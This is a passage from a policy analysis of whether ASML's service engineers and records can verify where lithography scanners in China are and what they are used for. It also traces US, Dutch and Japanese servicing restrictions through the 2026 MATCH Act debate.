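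ASML claims that the owner of an EUV machine needs ASML's people and equipment to take it apart and make it work again elsewhere. According to The Economist, ASML also says that its own engineers handle the components it ships to customers' fabs, which would make it harder for a customer to divert new parts.

| ASML's claim | Evidence behind it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 314 machines are in operation, none of them in China | Engineers' regular work at the machines, together with remote data | Little, if service is as constant as ASML describes |
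| ASML detects interruptions and lost connections | Remote monitoring | The cause, until someone checks |
| Customers cannot relocate a machine without ASML | The need for ASML's engineers and equipment | Removal by someone who wants only the parts |
| ASML's engineers handle the components it ships | Engineers' work in the fab | Parts from suppliers or second-hand dealers |
| ASML knows where the 26 decommissioned machines are | Records that ASML has not published | Who last saw each machine, and when |

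Apart from ASML's own monitoring, its customers' incentives also strengthened its case. EUV customers such as TSMC, Samsung and Intel paid around $250 million for each machine and need all the capacity they can get. For a complete working machine to reach China, one of them would have had to give it up and either hide the loss from ASML or persuade ASML to keep quiet. This makes the theft of a working machine much less likely than a leak of parts.

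### The 26 decommissioned machines

Most of ASML's arguments apply to machines that are running. A decommissioned scanner sends no data, so it cannot trigger an alert by going offline, and it needs no maintenance, so engineers have no routine reason to visit. ASML told US officials that it knew the exact location of all 340 EUV machines it had produced, including the 26 that have been decommissioned. It has not said publicly whether those 26 are in storage, in pieces or back at its own sites, or how it checks where they are.

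The argument about specialised handling is weaker here too. Careful handling preserves a machine's accuracy, but a buyer who wants to study the mirrors or the light source may not need the whole machine to work again, and could accept damage to the other parts.

Chinese engineers have a use for old parts. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) described a prototype EUV machine that a team of former ASML engineers built in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen. Two people familiar with the project told Reuters that the team was salvaging components from older ASML machines and buying others second-hand, sometimes through intermediary companies that hid the real buyer. The article does not connect these parts to the 26 decommissioned machines, and the older machines may well have been DUV models. It does show that Chinese engineers are more likely to obtain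 parts than a complete scanner.

To account for the 26, ASML would need a history of each machine from the day it stopped working. That would include the engineer's report on taking it out of service, serial numbers for the main modules, records of where each module went, and proof of destruction for those that ASML or the owner scrapped. A stored machine is easy to check because it stays in one place and an outsider can visit it. With only 26 machines, someone could check every one rather than a sample.

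### Why ASML's word did not settle the matter

ASML was trying to prove a negative, and according to Bloomberg, it was unclear what the US government wanted from the company or what information could end the dispute. ASML could keep adding detail about machines outside China without addressing whatever had caused the suspicion. The Economist reported that ASML had repeatedly asked for the evidence and received none.

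Trust was another problem. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg accused ASML of putting short-term profit above national security, and cited its rush to ship DUV scanners to China before new controls took effect, although those shipments were legal. An official who doubts the company's good faith will not accept a count that the company made itself, even if it is accurate. ASML also had a financial interest in the result, since its DUV business in China brought in about a third of its revenue in 2025.

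The two sides were also partly arguing about different things. Gilli and colleagues distinguish between China obtaining a full scanner, major subsystems or just components. ASML's document dealt mainly with full scanners, while the officials' most specific allegations were about components and transport equipment. A perfect record of where all 340 machines stood would not have answered those allegations, because it would not cover loose parts.

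No neutral body had examined either side's evidence. Outsiders can check ASML's total of 340 against the EUV sales it publishes each year, but this doesn't show where the machines are. An independent team with access to ASML's service logs could have visited a random sample of the 314 working machines. The US government could have shown the same team its evidence in confidence. Neither government has publicly announced such a check.

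### Could ASML make the same case for DUV?

ASML could make only a weaker case for its immersion scanners in China, partly because it would have to show something different. Any EUV machine in China is a breach, so ASML can defend itself by accounting for its EUV machines elsewhere. But hundreds of immersion scanners are in China legally, so a monitor would want to know whether each one is in the right building. That requires a list of serial numbers showing when and where each scanner was last seen.

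No such list is public, and outsiders have to estimate even the total. The Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington group that wants tighter controls, estimates that Chinese chipmakers imported 343 immersion scanners from ASML between 2012 and early 2026, excluding foreign-owned fabs in China (Tom's Hardware, *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*). Nobody can reconstruct the group's yearly figures from ASML's accounts, and it is unclear how many of the more advanced machines are running. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026) puts the number in operation at about 350. Its pseudonymous author claims thirty years in lithography and opposes the MATCH Act.

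ASML must know much more than this about where the scanners first went. The same group estimates that about 179 of the 343, or just over half, arrived in 2024 and 2025, so the installation records for those scanners are recent. The Dutch government should also have a record of the buyer for many of them, because it extended its licensing rules to the most common model in September 2024.

That information becomes less reliable as the scanners age, because their owners can move or sell them without involving ASML. ASML already offers refurbished early models from its NXT family, which includes China's main immersion scanners. Reuters found listings showing that older ASML lithography equipment was sold at auction in China as recently as October 2025.

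Remote monitoring might fill some of the gaps. According to @lithos_graphein, the immersion scanners in China generate machine data that even the fabs running them cannot see. If ASML received that data continuously, it could watch for lost connections, as it does with EUV machines. But Chinese owners can refuse to connect their machines, and ASML's public claims about detecting interruptions concern EUV.

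The owners' interests also differ. TSMC would want to know at once if one of its EUV machines disappeared. In a Chinese fab, the company that reports the scanner's location, requests service and controls the network connection may itself have moved the machine. ASML's engineers would then be the only outside witnesses, and they might visit twice a year.

Even a complete list from ASML would cover a shrinking share of China's capacity. Nikon would have to supply its own list, and Reuters has reported that China has begun producing immersion scanners itself. A fab could leave every ASML machine at its declared address and put Chinese-made ones somewhere else.

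## Judging what a scanner is used for

A scanner may stay at its declared site and still print chips that its owner promised not to make. An engineer can't tell directly from the machine which chips it prints, so they have to judge its use from indirect signs: how many wafers the scanner has exposed, how accurately the fab wants its layers aligned, which upgrades the fab orders, how worn the machine is, and what kind of fault the fab reports. Most of these signs matter because they may point to multi-patterning, the technique that lets a fab without EUV make advanced chips.

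### How multi-patterning works

An immersion scanner with a 38 nm limit can print 38 nm lines separated by 38 nm gaps. To double the density, the fab splits the pattern between two masks. It exposes the first mask and etches those lines, narrowing them to about 19 nm. It then coats the wafer with fresh resist and returns it to the scanner for the second mask, whose lines fall in the gaps between the first. Neighbouring lines end up about 19 nm apart.

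The hard part of splitting a layer into two exposures is aligning them. When a scanner prints a whole layer in one exposure, an alignment error shifts all the lines together, so the gaps between them stay the same. With two exposures, the error shifts one set of lines against the other. If the second set lands 4 nm off, the gaps alternate between 15 nm and 23 nm, and some neighbouring lines may short together. A fab that splits its layers therefore needs better overlay than one that prints each layer once.

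Fabs can also make a dense pattern by exposing the lines once and then doubling them. They print widely spaced lines, deposit a thin film on the sides of each one, and remove the original line, which leaves two finer lines of film. The fab usually needs further exposures to cut these into useful shapes, but the total number of exposures differs from what it would be with two or more masks. Two fabs making similar chips may therefore send a wafer through the scanner a different number of times.

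Published counts of lithography steps for 7 nm chips vary. The American Enterprise Institute gives a dozen critical layers, each exposed two to four times, which comes to 24 to 48 exposures. *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, from Tom's Hardware, gives up to 34 patterning steps with DUV and nine with EUV. *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions three to four uses of the machine "on a single chip", which makes sense only as a count for one layer.

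Multi-patterning isn't suspicious in itself, because memory makers use it too and even EUV customers sometimes expose a layer more than once. Maruccia reports in *ASML's most advanced EUV machine is now central to Intel's comeback strategy* that Intel's newest scanner has a redesigned wafer store that improves performance in multi-pass production.

### What a count of exposures can show

An exposure here means one pass of a wafer through the scanner. A wafer that returns for a second mask counts twice. (Each pass consists of about a hundred separate flashes across the wafer, so a monitor would have to check which of the two a machine's log records.)

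Suppose an engineer learns that a fab's immersion scanners made a million exposures last year. The number of wafers behind that figure depends on the product:

| Immersion exposures per wafer | Wafers from a million exposures | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | Assumed for an older chip, one exposure per critical layer |
| 24 | about 42,000 | 7 nm, a dozen critical layers exposed twice |
| 34 | about 29,000 | 7 nm, Tom's Hardware's upper figure |
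| 48 | about 21,000 | 7 nm, a dozen critical layers exposed four times |

The same million exposures fit every row, so to identify the product, the monitor also needs to know how many wafers the fab processed. Vendors' engineers have no reason to know that figure, so it would have to come from the fab's declarations or its purchases of blank wafers.

Even with both figures, a fab could hide a small advanced line inside a large ordinary one. Suppose a fab makes ten million immersion exposures a year, all on older chips at ten per wafer. If it diverts 340,000 of them to 7 nm production, it can process 10,000 advanced wafers at 34 exposures each, and its average rises only from 10 exposures per wafer to 10.2. Test wafers and repeat exposures after mistakes could easily account for the difference. At sixty large dies per wafer, with one in five working, the hidden line would yield 120,000 AI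 dies a year.

An exposure count is more useful for setting an upper limit on production. A fab whose immersion scanners made only a million exposures cannot have made more than about 29,000 wafers at 7 nm, assuming 34 exposures per wafer, or about 350,000 working dies on the same assumptions. That is well short of Huawei's reported target of 1.6 million dies for 2026. But the limit depends on the assumptions, and if the fab needed only 24 exposures per wafer and half its dies worked, it could make 1.25 million working dies.

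The ceiling also has to cover all the immersion scanners in the fab, because a wafer can visit several of them. One scanner that printed a single critical exposure on each wafer could contribute to a million advanced wafers a year. Chinese-made machines would not appear in the vendors' counts. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* cites a plan to build about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, with SMIC among the expected customers. Those machines still need testing and are far from matching ASML's, but even a few would make a total based on ASML's records unreliable.

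### Other signs an engineer might meet

A fab's request for very accurate alignment suggests multi-patterning, but how strongly depends on exactly what it asks for. ASML's NXT:2100i immersion scanner has a specified overlay of 1.3 nm, according to Tom's Hardware. A customer that wants the machine restored to that figure after a repair is asking only for the performance it bought, whatever chips it makes. A request to align two particular exposures more closely than the specification would be stronger evidence of multi-patterning. Even then, the fab might be trying to waste fewer wafers of a chip it already makes, or to match several scanners so that any of them can print the next layer.

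Upgrades are also uncertain evidence of what a scanner is used for. An upgrade that improves overlay makes multi-patterning easier, while one that only adds speed helps with any product. US regulators have treated some upgrades as warning signs. The American Enterprise Institute notes that a rule of December 2024 restricted licences for software that could reconfigure DUV machines for multi-patterning. The vendor's sales office would know about an order for such an upgrade before any engineer. The lack of an order proves little, however, because Chinese engineers have reportedly developed their own tools for making 7 nm chips on older ASML equipment.

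Heavy wear shows that a scanner has been busy, but it does not reliably show which chips the scanner made. CSIS points out that repeated exposures mean more use of each machine and therefore more maintenance, but scanners are so expensive that fabs try to keep them running whatever they make. A scanner working at full speed on 28 nm chips makes as many exposures in a year as one working at full speed on 7 nm chips, and will probably wear at a similar rate. Light wear is more informative because it limits how much the machine can have produced.

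The kind of fault a fab reports can be the closest thing an engineer has to direct evidence of what a scanner is used for. If the fab complains that the second exposure of a layer is misaligned with the first, the engineer knows that the fab splits that layer's pattern across exposures. The fab could still be making memory chips or phone processors, however. A cautious fab could also avoid revealing the split by reporting a general overlay problem and letting the engineer reproduce it on test wafers.

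An engineer may also occasionally see the product when a wafer jams or breaks inside the scanner. The finest lines are too small to see, but the grid of dies is visible, and a wafer with sixty large dies looks different from one with several hundred small ones. Large dies would fit an AI processor, but also an ordinary server processor or a large image sensor.

Several weak signs together may be weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose a monitor thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that a fab is secretly making 7 nm chips, and that heavy wear is twice as common in fabs that do. Finding heavy wear raises the chance to 18 percent. If the monitor then treats a high exposure count and frequent repair calls as separate evidence, each doubling the odds again, the chance appears to reach 47 percent. But plenty of orders for older chips could produce all three signs, in which case the monitor would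 have counted the fab's busyness three times.

### SMIC's chips for Huawei

In 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with the Kirin 9000S, a 7 nm processor made by SMIC. According to CSIS, US export controls had explicitly sought to keep SMIC from making chips more advanced than 10 nm. SMIC made the processor by multi-patterning on DUV scanners it had bought years earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *The US wants ASML to stop servicing its advanced chipmaking tools*.

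Slashdot's *Huawei's Profit Doubles With Made-in-China Chip Breakthrough* quotes a Bloomberg report in which unnamed people said SMIC had used ASML's immersion machines with other companies' tools. ASML declined to comment, and the report did not suggest that ASML's sales had broken export rules. Fortune (2024) reported that SMIC had also used machines from the American companies Lam and Applied Materials, and had obtained them before the US banned such sales in October 2022.

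Only part of what ASML knew is public. It certainly knew what its scanners could do. Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind* reports that the company kept shipping models such as the NXT:2000i, which can make 7 nm-class and even 5 nm-class chips. The industry also knew that SMIC relied on multi-patterning. In *ASML CEO Wennink calls fairness of US export controls into question*, van Gerven wrote that SMIC had needed to "double down" on it because it lacked EUV. The article was about an interview with Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, but it is not clear whether he made this point. SMIC had been selling 7 nm chips since 2022, a year before the phone appeared.

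Wennink's public comments after the phone's release do not establish how much he knew beforehand. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news outlet, reported his view that export controls could not completely isolate China. The outlet itself concluded that Huawei's chip should surprise nobody, so that conclusion is not evidence that ASML had known about this particular chip.

No public evidence shows whether ASML's engineers noticed the work on Huawei's chip, or told anyone if they did. In October 2023 Air Freight News carried a report that new rules would stop ASML from shipping certain machines to six Chinese fabs, including one of SMIC's, but it was unclear whether that fab had made the chip. The US export control agency did not answer questions about it. Under the same rules ASML could still sell its NXT:1980Di immersion scanner to Chinese fabs that made older chips, but not to those near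 the cutting edge. The legality of a sale therefore depended on what the fab produced, which is hard for a visiting engineer to establish.

The best public evidence of what SMIC was making came from the finished product. Tom's Hardware credits TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to study them, with finding that SMIC was using multi-patterning to make 7 nm chips. Anyone could buy the phone containing the chip, and a chip carries physical traces of the process that made it. AI processors that go straight into guarded data centres would be harder to obtain. If a sample is available, though, examining it would reveal more about the process than repeated service visits would.

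The case also shows how a correct observation could lead to a wrong conclusion. An engineer who recognised multi-patterning at SMIC in 2023 and reported AI chip production might have been looking at phone processors, since the scanner does much the same work for both, with different masks. The suspicion would still have been reasonable, because SMIC and Huawei planned to use the same process for AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware.

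### SwaySure and the CETC subsidiary

Two later controversies concerned whom ASML had helped more than what any scanner had printed. In one, unnamed senior US officials told Bloomberg in June 2026 that ASML was giving technological support to SwaySure Technology, a Huawei partner, to make SwaySure more resilient to US rules. In 2024 the US government had put SwaySure on its Entity List, which restricts trade with named companies.

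The officials gave no details, and SwaySure did not respond to Bloomberg. In its published reply, ASML did not name SwaySure. It denied that it would knowingly break an agreement with any government and said it had adjusted its business to each new export rule. US rules still allowed some kinds of foreign business with SwaySure, and the US government had not used its power to make ASML stop.

The allegation is too vague for outsiders to test. "Technological support" could mean a routine repair, training for SwaySure's technicians, or help with a new manufacturing process. ASML's work orders would probably show which of these happened and when. They would be much less useful for deciding whether the purpose was to resist sanctions, because a fab that learns to repair its own scanners both saves money and depends less on the vendor.

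The other controversy began in December 2025, when the Dutch television news programme Nieuwsuur reported that ASML had sold parts to a subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group (CETC), a state-owned supplier to the Chinese military. Techzine identifies the recipient as CETC's 24th Research Institute in Chongqing, whose brochures describe it as home to China's only national laboratory for military chips. Nieuwsuur also found that ASML had delivered a DUV machine to the Shenzhen International Quantum Academy in February 2024.

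ASML said it could not confirm the report. It said it followed all export laws, so anything it had sold either had a licence or did not need one, according to Reuters' *Leading Chip Equipment Maker ASML Sales Linked to Chinese Military* (2025). The Dutch government said that some components do not need a licence. Both addressed whether the sales were legal, but neither said what the institute did with the equipment.

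The report also drew criticism from outside the company. In *ASML deserved better*, van der Lugt (2025), a China specialist at the Leiden Asia Center, objected that the journalists cited four anonymous experts who called the parts crucial but did not say which parts ASML supplied or for which machines. She also argued that quantum sensors, one of the military applications the programme had raised, use older kinds of chip made on old machines, and that customers can often buy the parts second-hand if ASML refuses to sell them.

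Her point about old machines means that an inspection can miss military use. If a military laboratory needs only older chips, its scanner will show no signs of multi-patterning. An engineer could inspect the machine thoroughly, find it suited only to ordinary chips, and not know that the chips were for missiles. The customer's name, which the vendor has on its invoices, would be far better evidence. A rule about who may own or service a scanner is therefore much easier to check from vendor records than a rule about what the scanner makes. Commercial chipmakers are harder to judge than military institutes because they print chips for many customers.

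### What an engineer could conclude

The table assumes an honest engineer with ordinary service access, in a fab that shares no production records.

| Possible use | Conclusion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Critical layers of 7 nm chips on a mercury-lamp scanner | Could rule out | The machine's smallest features are about 280 nm |
| Production on a scanner that is in pieces or waiting for an essential part | Could rule out for those dates | The machine cannot run |
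| More 7 nm wafers than the fab's exposure count allows | Could rule out | The count sets a ceiling, if it covers every immersion scanner and the assumed exposures per wafer are sound |
| Multi-patterning on an immersion scanner | Could suspect, and sometimes confirm | A fault between two exposures of one layer is close to proof; wear and upgrades are not |
| 7 nm logic rather than memory or another multi-patterned chip | Could suspect | Alignment requests may fit several products |
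| AI processors rather than phone processors | Usually could not see | The process can be the same, and engineers rarely see the dies |
| Chips for a military customer of a commercial fab | Could not see | Nothing about the scanner depends on who buys the chips |

Applications specialists, who see more of a customer's production, might do better on the fourth and fifth rows.

The American Enterprise Institute proposes to avoid much of this difficulty by basing export controls on what a scanner can do instead of what the buyer declares. Regulators can measure overlay, aperture and wavelength before a machine leaves the factory, so they would not need to find out later what it was printing. However, such a rule would also block sales to fabs that really do make older chips on capable machines. By itself, it would not affect the immersion scanners already in China, so the institute also wants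 to restrict their servicing.

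## How servicing restrictions changed access to Chinese fabs

Others besides the American Enterprise Institute want to cut off service to Chinese fabs. Since October 2022, US law has kept American toolmakers' engineers out of China's most advanced fabs. In early December 2026, ASML's and Nikon's engineers could still legally work there, but the US Congress was close to requiring American permission for their visits.

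Governments can restrict servicing by barring certain people from doing the work, withholding the spare parts and software it needs, or putting a particular fab off limits. These restrictions differ in how much they hinder monitoring. An engineer who arrives without the right part can't finish the repair but can still read the machine's serial number, so a ban on parts alone would still allow some confirmation of where machines are. That access probably wouldn't last, because a fab has little reason to admit an engineer who can't fix anything.

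### The US rule of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department published a rule aimed at Chinese fabs that made advanced chips. It covered logic chips at 16 or 14 nm and below and set separate thresholds for memory. US persons now needed a licence to service equipment at such a fab or support it in other ways, even if the equipment came from another country and fell outside US export law.

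The rule depended on who the engineer was rather than on the machine. A Dutch engineer employed in the Netherlands could still repair a scanner at SMIC, while an American colleague with the same training needed a licence even to help. Officials would start from a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned fabs, so few applicants could expect a licence.

Within days, ASML told its US employees to stop serving customers in China, directly or indirectly, while it worked out which fabs the rule covered. This instruction was broader than the rule because it applied to all Chinese customers, not just the advanced ones. A week later, ASML told investors that it expected little direct effect, since it could keep shipping its DUV machines from Europe. It also had engineers who were not US persons. There is no public figure for how many people the instruction removed from Chinese fabs.

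American toolmakers could not avoid the rule by sending engineers who were not US persons, because the companies themselves are US persons and their spare parts come under US export law whoever carries them. KLA, which makes inspection equipment, and Lam Research, which makes etching machines, withdrew their engineers from YMTC, China's largest maker of flash memory, and stopped supporting the equipment they had installed there.

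Those companies did not leave China altogether, because the rule applied only to particular fabs. *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, a December 2026 analysis in the Hindustan Times, notes that Applied Materials, another American toolmaker, still earns a larger share of its revenue in China than ASML does. ASML's share was 19 percent in the first nine months of 2026.

YMTC kept growing after the vendors withdrew their engineers. Four years later, IO+ reported that YMTC and CXMT, a Chinese DRAM maker, had stockpiled enough ASML DUV machines for three years of expansion. YMTC is only one case, and a flash memory maker may cope better than a logic fab, but it suggests that a fab can keep growing after losing several vendors' engineers. Outsiders would then know less about a site that is still producing chips.

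In October 2023, the Commerce Department relaxed its rule on US persons by exempting individuals who worked for companies based in the United States or in listed allied countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. This rule therefore no longer barred ASML's American employees from servicing Dutch scanners in China. It is unclear whether ASML sent any of them back. American companies gained much less, because the restrictions on the companies themselves and on their parts remained.

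### The Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023

The Netherlands and Japan had no rule like the American one, but in 2023 each added chipmaking equipment to its list of goods that need an export licence. Japan's additions took effect on 23 July and covered 23 types of equipment. The Dutch additions followed on 1 September and covered immersion scanners with an overlay of 1.5 nm or better, which in ASML's range meant the NXT:2000i and later models.

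Neither measure took away anyone's right to visit a fab. The Dutch rules covered the restricted scanners and their software and technology, so ASML needed permission to send some of the things its engineers use. But an engineer who carried no controlled parts and passed on no controlled knowledge was not exporting anything. The European Union's general export regulation treats repair and maintenance as "technical assistance", but it requires an authorisation mainly where the equipment may be used for weapons of mass destruction or for a military purpose in a country under an arms embargo.

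This difference between selling and servicing became the main complaint in Washington. According to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an article in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, both governments let their companies service equipment in Chinese fabs even where they would now forbid its sale. The maker of a scanner that SMIC bought in 2021 could keep servicing it after 2023, though SMIC could no longer expect a licence for another.

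In the short run, the new controls probably brought more of ASML's engineers into Chinese fabs. Chinese chipmakers bought heavily while they still could. Their share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 percent in 2022 to 40 percent in 2024, according to Hindustan Times. About half of China's immersion fleet probably arrived in 2024 and 2025, and each new scanner needed an installation team for weeks or months.

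### US pressure and the changes of 2024

In the spring of 2024 the Biden administration asked the Dutch and Japanese governments to stop their companies from servicing the most advanced equipment in China. By July, Bloomberg reported that Washington had threatened to use the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology. Using the rule would have let US officials decide, without Dutch agreement, what ASML could do in China.

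The Dutch government made a narrower change that did not ban servicing. From 7 September 2024, it required export licences for two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The United States had claimed authority over sales of these models to advanced Chinese fabs since 2023, so the change, which ASML called technical, mostly moved licensing decisions from the US government to the Dutch government.

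The US rules of 2 December 2024 added 140 names to the Entity List and extended US authority to more foreign-made equipment. They exempted equipment exported from the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls. American companies therefore lost more Chinese customers, while ASML and Nikon kept the access their governments allowed. According to ChinaTalk, the last substantive update of US controls on chipmaking equipment came that month.

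| Date | Change | Who lost access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US persons need a licence to support advanced Chinese fabs | Lam's and KLA's engineers at those fabs; ASML's US staff, for a time, at all Chinese customers |
| July 2023 | Japan requires licences to export 23 types of equipment | No engineers |
| September 2023 | The Netherlands requires licences for the NXT:2000i and later models | No engineers, but some parts and software now need a licence |
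| October 2023 | The US exempts individuals working for American and allied companies | Nobody; ASML's US staff could return under this rule |
| September 2024 | The Netherlands requires licences for the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | No general loss |
| December 2024 | The US lists 140 more entities and extends its controls | American companies at the newly listed fabs |

### Did the Dutch servicing licences lapse?

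In August 2024 Bloomberg reported that the Dutch government would probably not renew some of ASML's licences for servicing and spare parts in China when they expired at the end of the year. In June 2026 it reported that the Dutch and Japanese governments had resisted American efforts to bar their companies' engineers from restricted machines already in China. The second report suggests that ASML kept more of its access after 2024 than the first had implied.

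ASML's licences to service machines in Chinese fabs did not lapse in 2024. ChinaTalk, writing after April 2026, notes that ASML can still service advanced lithography machines in Chinese fabs known to make advanced chips. US lawmakers introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to end this access, and Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, was still warning that year about what a servicing ban would cost the company. Both the bill and the warning would have made little sense if the licences had already lapsed.

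Bloomberg may nevertheless have been right in August 2024 about what the government intended. The licences had four months left, and the article concerned only some of them. The government could have changed its mind, or refused licences for a few fabs and renewed the rest. It has not published ASML's individual licences, so outsiders can't tell which happened.

The two reports also differ in subject, since the first was about licences for parts, software and technology leaving the Netherlands and the second was about engineers, many of whom are already in China.

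There is good evidence that engineers continued to have access to Chinese fabs, but only indirect evidence that spare parts continued to arrive. If IO+ is right that yields fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance, a complete stop to parts at the end of 2024 should have hurt Chinese fabs by the middle of 2026. Yet Hindustan Times describes SMIC as still making Huawei's Ascend 950, an AI processor, on its DUV machines in December 2026. Some parts very likely got through, although SMIC could also have relied on stockpiles and the second-hand market.

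Software is the least understood part of the restrictions. The US restricts multi-patterning software, but it is unclear whether ASML can still send routine updates for the newest restricted scanners. An engineer might therefore be allowed to replace a worn part at SMIC but not to install the latest software on the same machine.

### The talks of 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration took up the same request soon after taking office. In February 2025, Bloomberg reported that US officials had met Dutch and Japanese officials to discuss stopping engineers at ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron from maintaining equipment in China. No Dutch or Japanese ban on servicing followed. According to ChinaTalk, the administration was reluctant to update US chip controls and considered loosening them.

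By the spring of 2026, the talks with ASML had turned to the suspected EUV machine, and Congress had started writing its own rules on servicing. A law is harder to adjust than a licence, which matters for monitoring because officials can let an engineer into a particular fab only if the law allows exceptions.

### The servicing provisions of the MATCH Act

US Congress' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) is intended to make American and allied controls match. The House bill, as introduced on 2 April, would give US officials 150 days to persuade allied governments to adopt equivalent rules. If they failed, the officials would have to "require a license for all servicing" of covered equipment at listed fabs and "implement a policy of denial", which in practice would ban that servicing.

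The bill defines servicing broadly. It covers installation, calibration, repair, diagnosis, software updates, training, applications support and even sharing good maintenance practice, whether in person or remotely. ASML therefore could not keep its engineers at home and guide a fab's technicians by video instead. It is less clear whether ASML could still receive data from a scanner if it gave the fab no advice in return, though this could reasonably be called diagnosis.

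The bill covers equipment just as broadly. It applies to items with any controlled American content, and to items containing a chip presumably designed or made with American technology. Almost every modern scanner contains such a chip. The rule would therefore cover Canon's simplest machines at a listed fab as well as ASML's best ones.

The bill as introduced singles out immersion scanners, listing them by name "regardless of overlay", and applies its policy of denial for their export and servicing to all of China. A fab making 28 nm chips for cars would have lost access to ASML's engineers, as would SMIC's most advanced fabs. The only exception was for existing foreign-owned fabs, such as Samsung's in Xi'an.

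Michael Baumgartner, the Republican who introduced the House bill, then offered a softer version for the House Foreign Affairs Committee's session on 22 April. US Congress' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) keeps the definition of servicing but changes much of what surrounds it:

| | Bill as introduced | Substitute of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to adopt matching controls | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
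| Servicing at listed fabs | Licence needed, with a policy of denial | Licence needed |
| Servicing immersion scanners elsewhere in China | Licence needed, with a policy of denial | Licence needed |
| Chinese chipmakers covered whatever they make | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC |
| Existing foreign-owned fabs | Exempt in general | Exempt in general |
| Expiry | After five years | After five years |

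In their definitions of a listed fab, both the introduced bill and the substitute refer to SMIC, CXMT and YMTC through an earlier defence law rather than by name. ChinaTalk identifies the companies. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes all five chipmakers as named in the bill, which fits the introduced version. Under the substitute, a Huawei or Hua Hong fab would count only if it made advanced chips or fell under another heading. A monitor would have to establish what such a fab makes before knowing whether the servicing rule applies, and engineers find that question the hardest to answer.

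How much softer the substitute is depends on how one vague sentence is read. Exports to listed fabs face a presumption of denial, whereas servicing needs only a licence. But officials must certify to Congress each year that servicing applications "are reviewed under the same standard". This could mean that American and allied officials should treat applications alike, or that servicing applications should face the presumption of denial that the preceding sentence sets for exports. On the second reading, ASML could apply for permission to repair a scanner at SMIC but would expect a refusal.

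Washington would also need jurisdiction over a Dutch engineer working on a Dutch machine in China. The substitute suggests restricting what anyone may do with essential components that already fall under US law. It tells officials to consider components such as DUV light sources, which ASML's American subsidiary Cymer makes in San Diego. The substitute also mentions General Prohibition 10, an existing rule that forbids people to service an item they know was exported illegally. Unlike the 2022 rule, these restrictions do not depend on the engineer's nationality, so ASML could not comply by sending different engineers.

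The committee advanced the bill on 22 April, according to the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*, which doesn't give the vote count. *Bolting the door on China's chipmaking machines*, an anonymous web page, reports a vote of 36 to 8. That is plausible for a bill with 19 Republican and nine Democratic co-sponsors, but it needs to be confirmed against the committee's record.

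Four senators introduced the Senate version, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (US Congress, 2026), on 13 April. According to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026), this version kept the 150-day deadline and the policy of denying licences for repairs, software updates and other technical services. Negotiators from the two chambers therefore had to choose between the Senate's near-ban and the House's licence requirement.

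### The Dutch objections

The Dutch government objects above all to a foreign parliament deciding what a Dutch company may do in China. Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, reported that the government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners. According to IO+, the government wants to keep deciding case by case. IO+ also reported that Prime Minister Rob Jetten and the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, raised their concerns at high-level meetings in Washington.

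Dutch criticism sharpened as the vote approached. Tom Berendsen, the foreign minister, told reporters in Beijing on 25 November that the Dutch aimed to make sure the bill did not pass, according to Zhang. The next day Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went "far, far too far". Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, also reports Sjoerdsma's warning that ASML could end up unable to do business in China at all.

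Members of the Dutch parliament largely agreed with him, and The Hague Insider's *Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act* (2026) describes them as rallying behind ASML. The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the parliament wrote to Congress in early December, arguing that the restrictions would undermine the technological lead Washington wanted to protect.

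ASML's figures suggest that Sjoerdsma was not exaggerating much, at least about an outright ban. Dassen said that a full ban on servicing could cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15 percent and its operating income by 16 to 17 percent. ASML expects only about 20 percent of its 2026 sales to come from China, so it would lose nearly three-quarters of its business there. That is far more than its usual estimated service revenue in China, so the forecast must also include lost sales of new machines, since a fab would be unlikely to pay tens of millions of euros for a scanner that ASML was not allowed to install.

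Dassen also argued that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing technology, though ASML has an obvious interest in saying so. The pseudonymous lithography veteran @lithos_graphein told Hindustan Times that if ASML had to stop servicing its scanners, Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese lithography company that could hire ASML's local staff, would probably take over. The same engineers might then keep repairing the machines, but no vendor outside China would receive their reports.

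Japan has said much less in public. Its government resisted American requests to restrict servicing, according to Bloomberg, and its companies may still service restricted equipment in China. Nikon would face the same American licence requirement as ASML.

### Where the bill stood in December 2026

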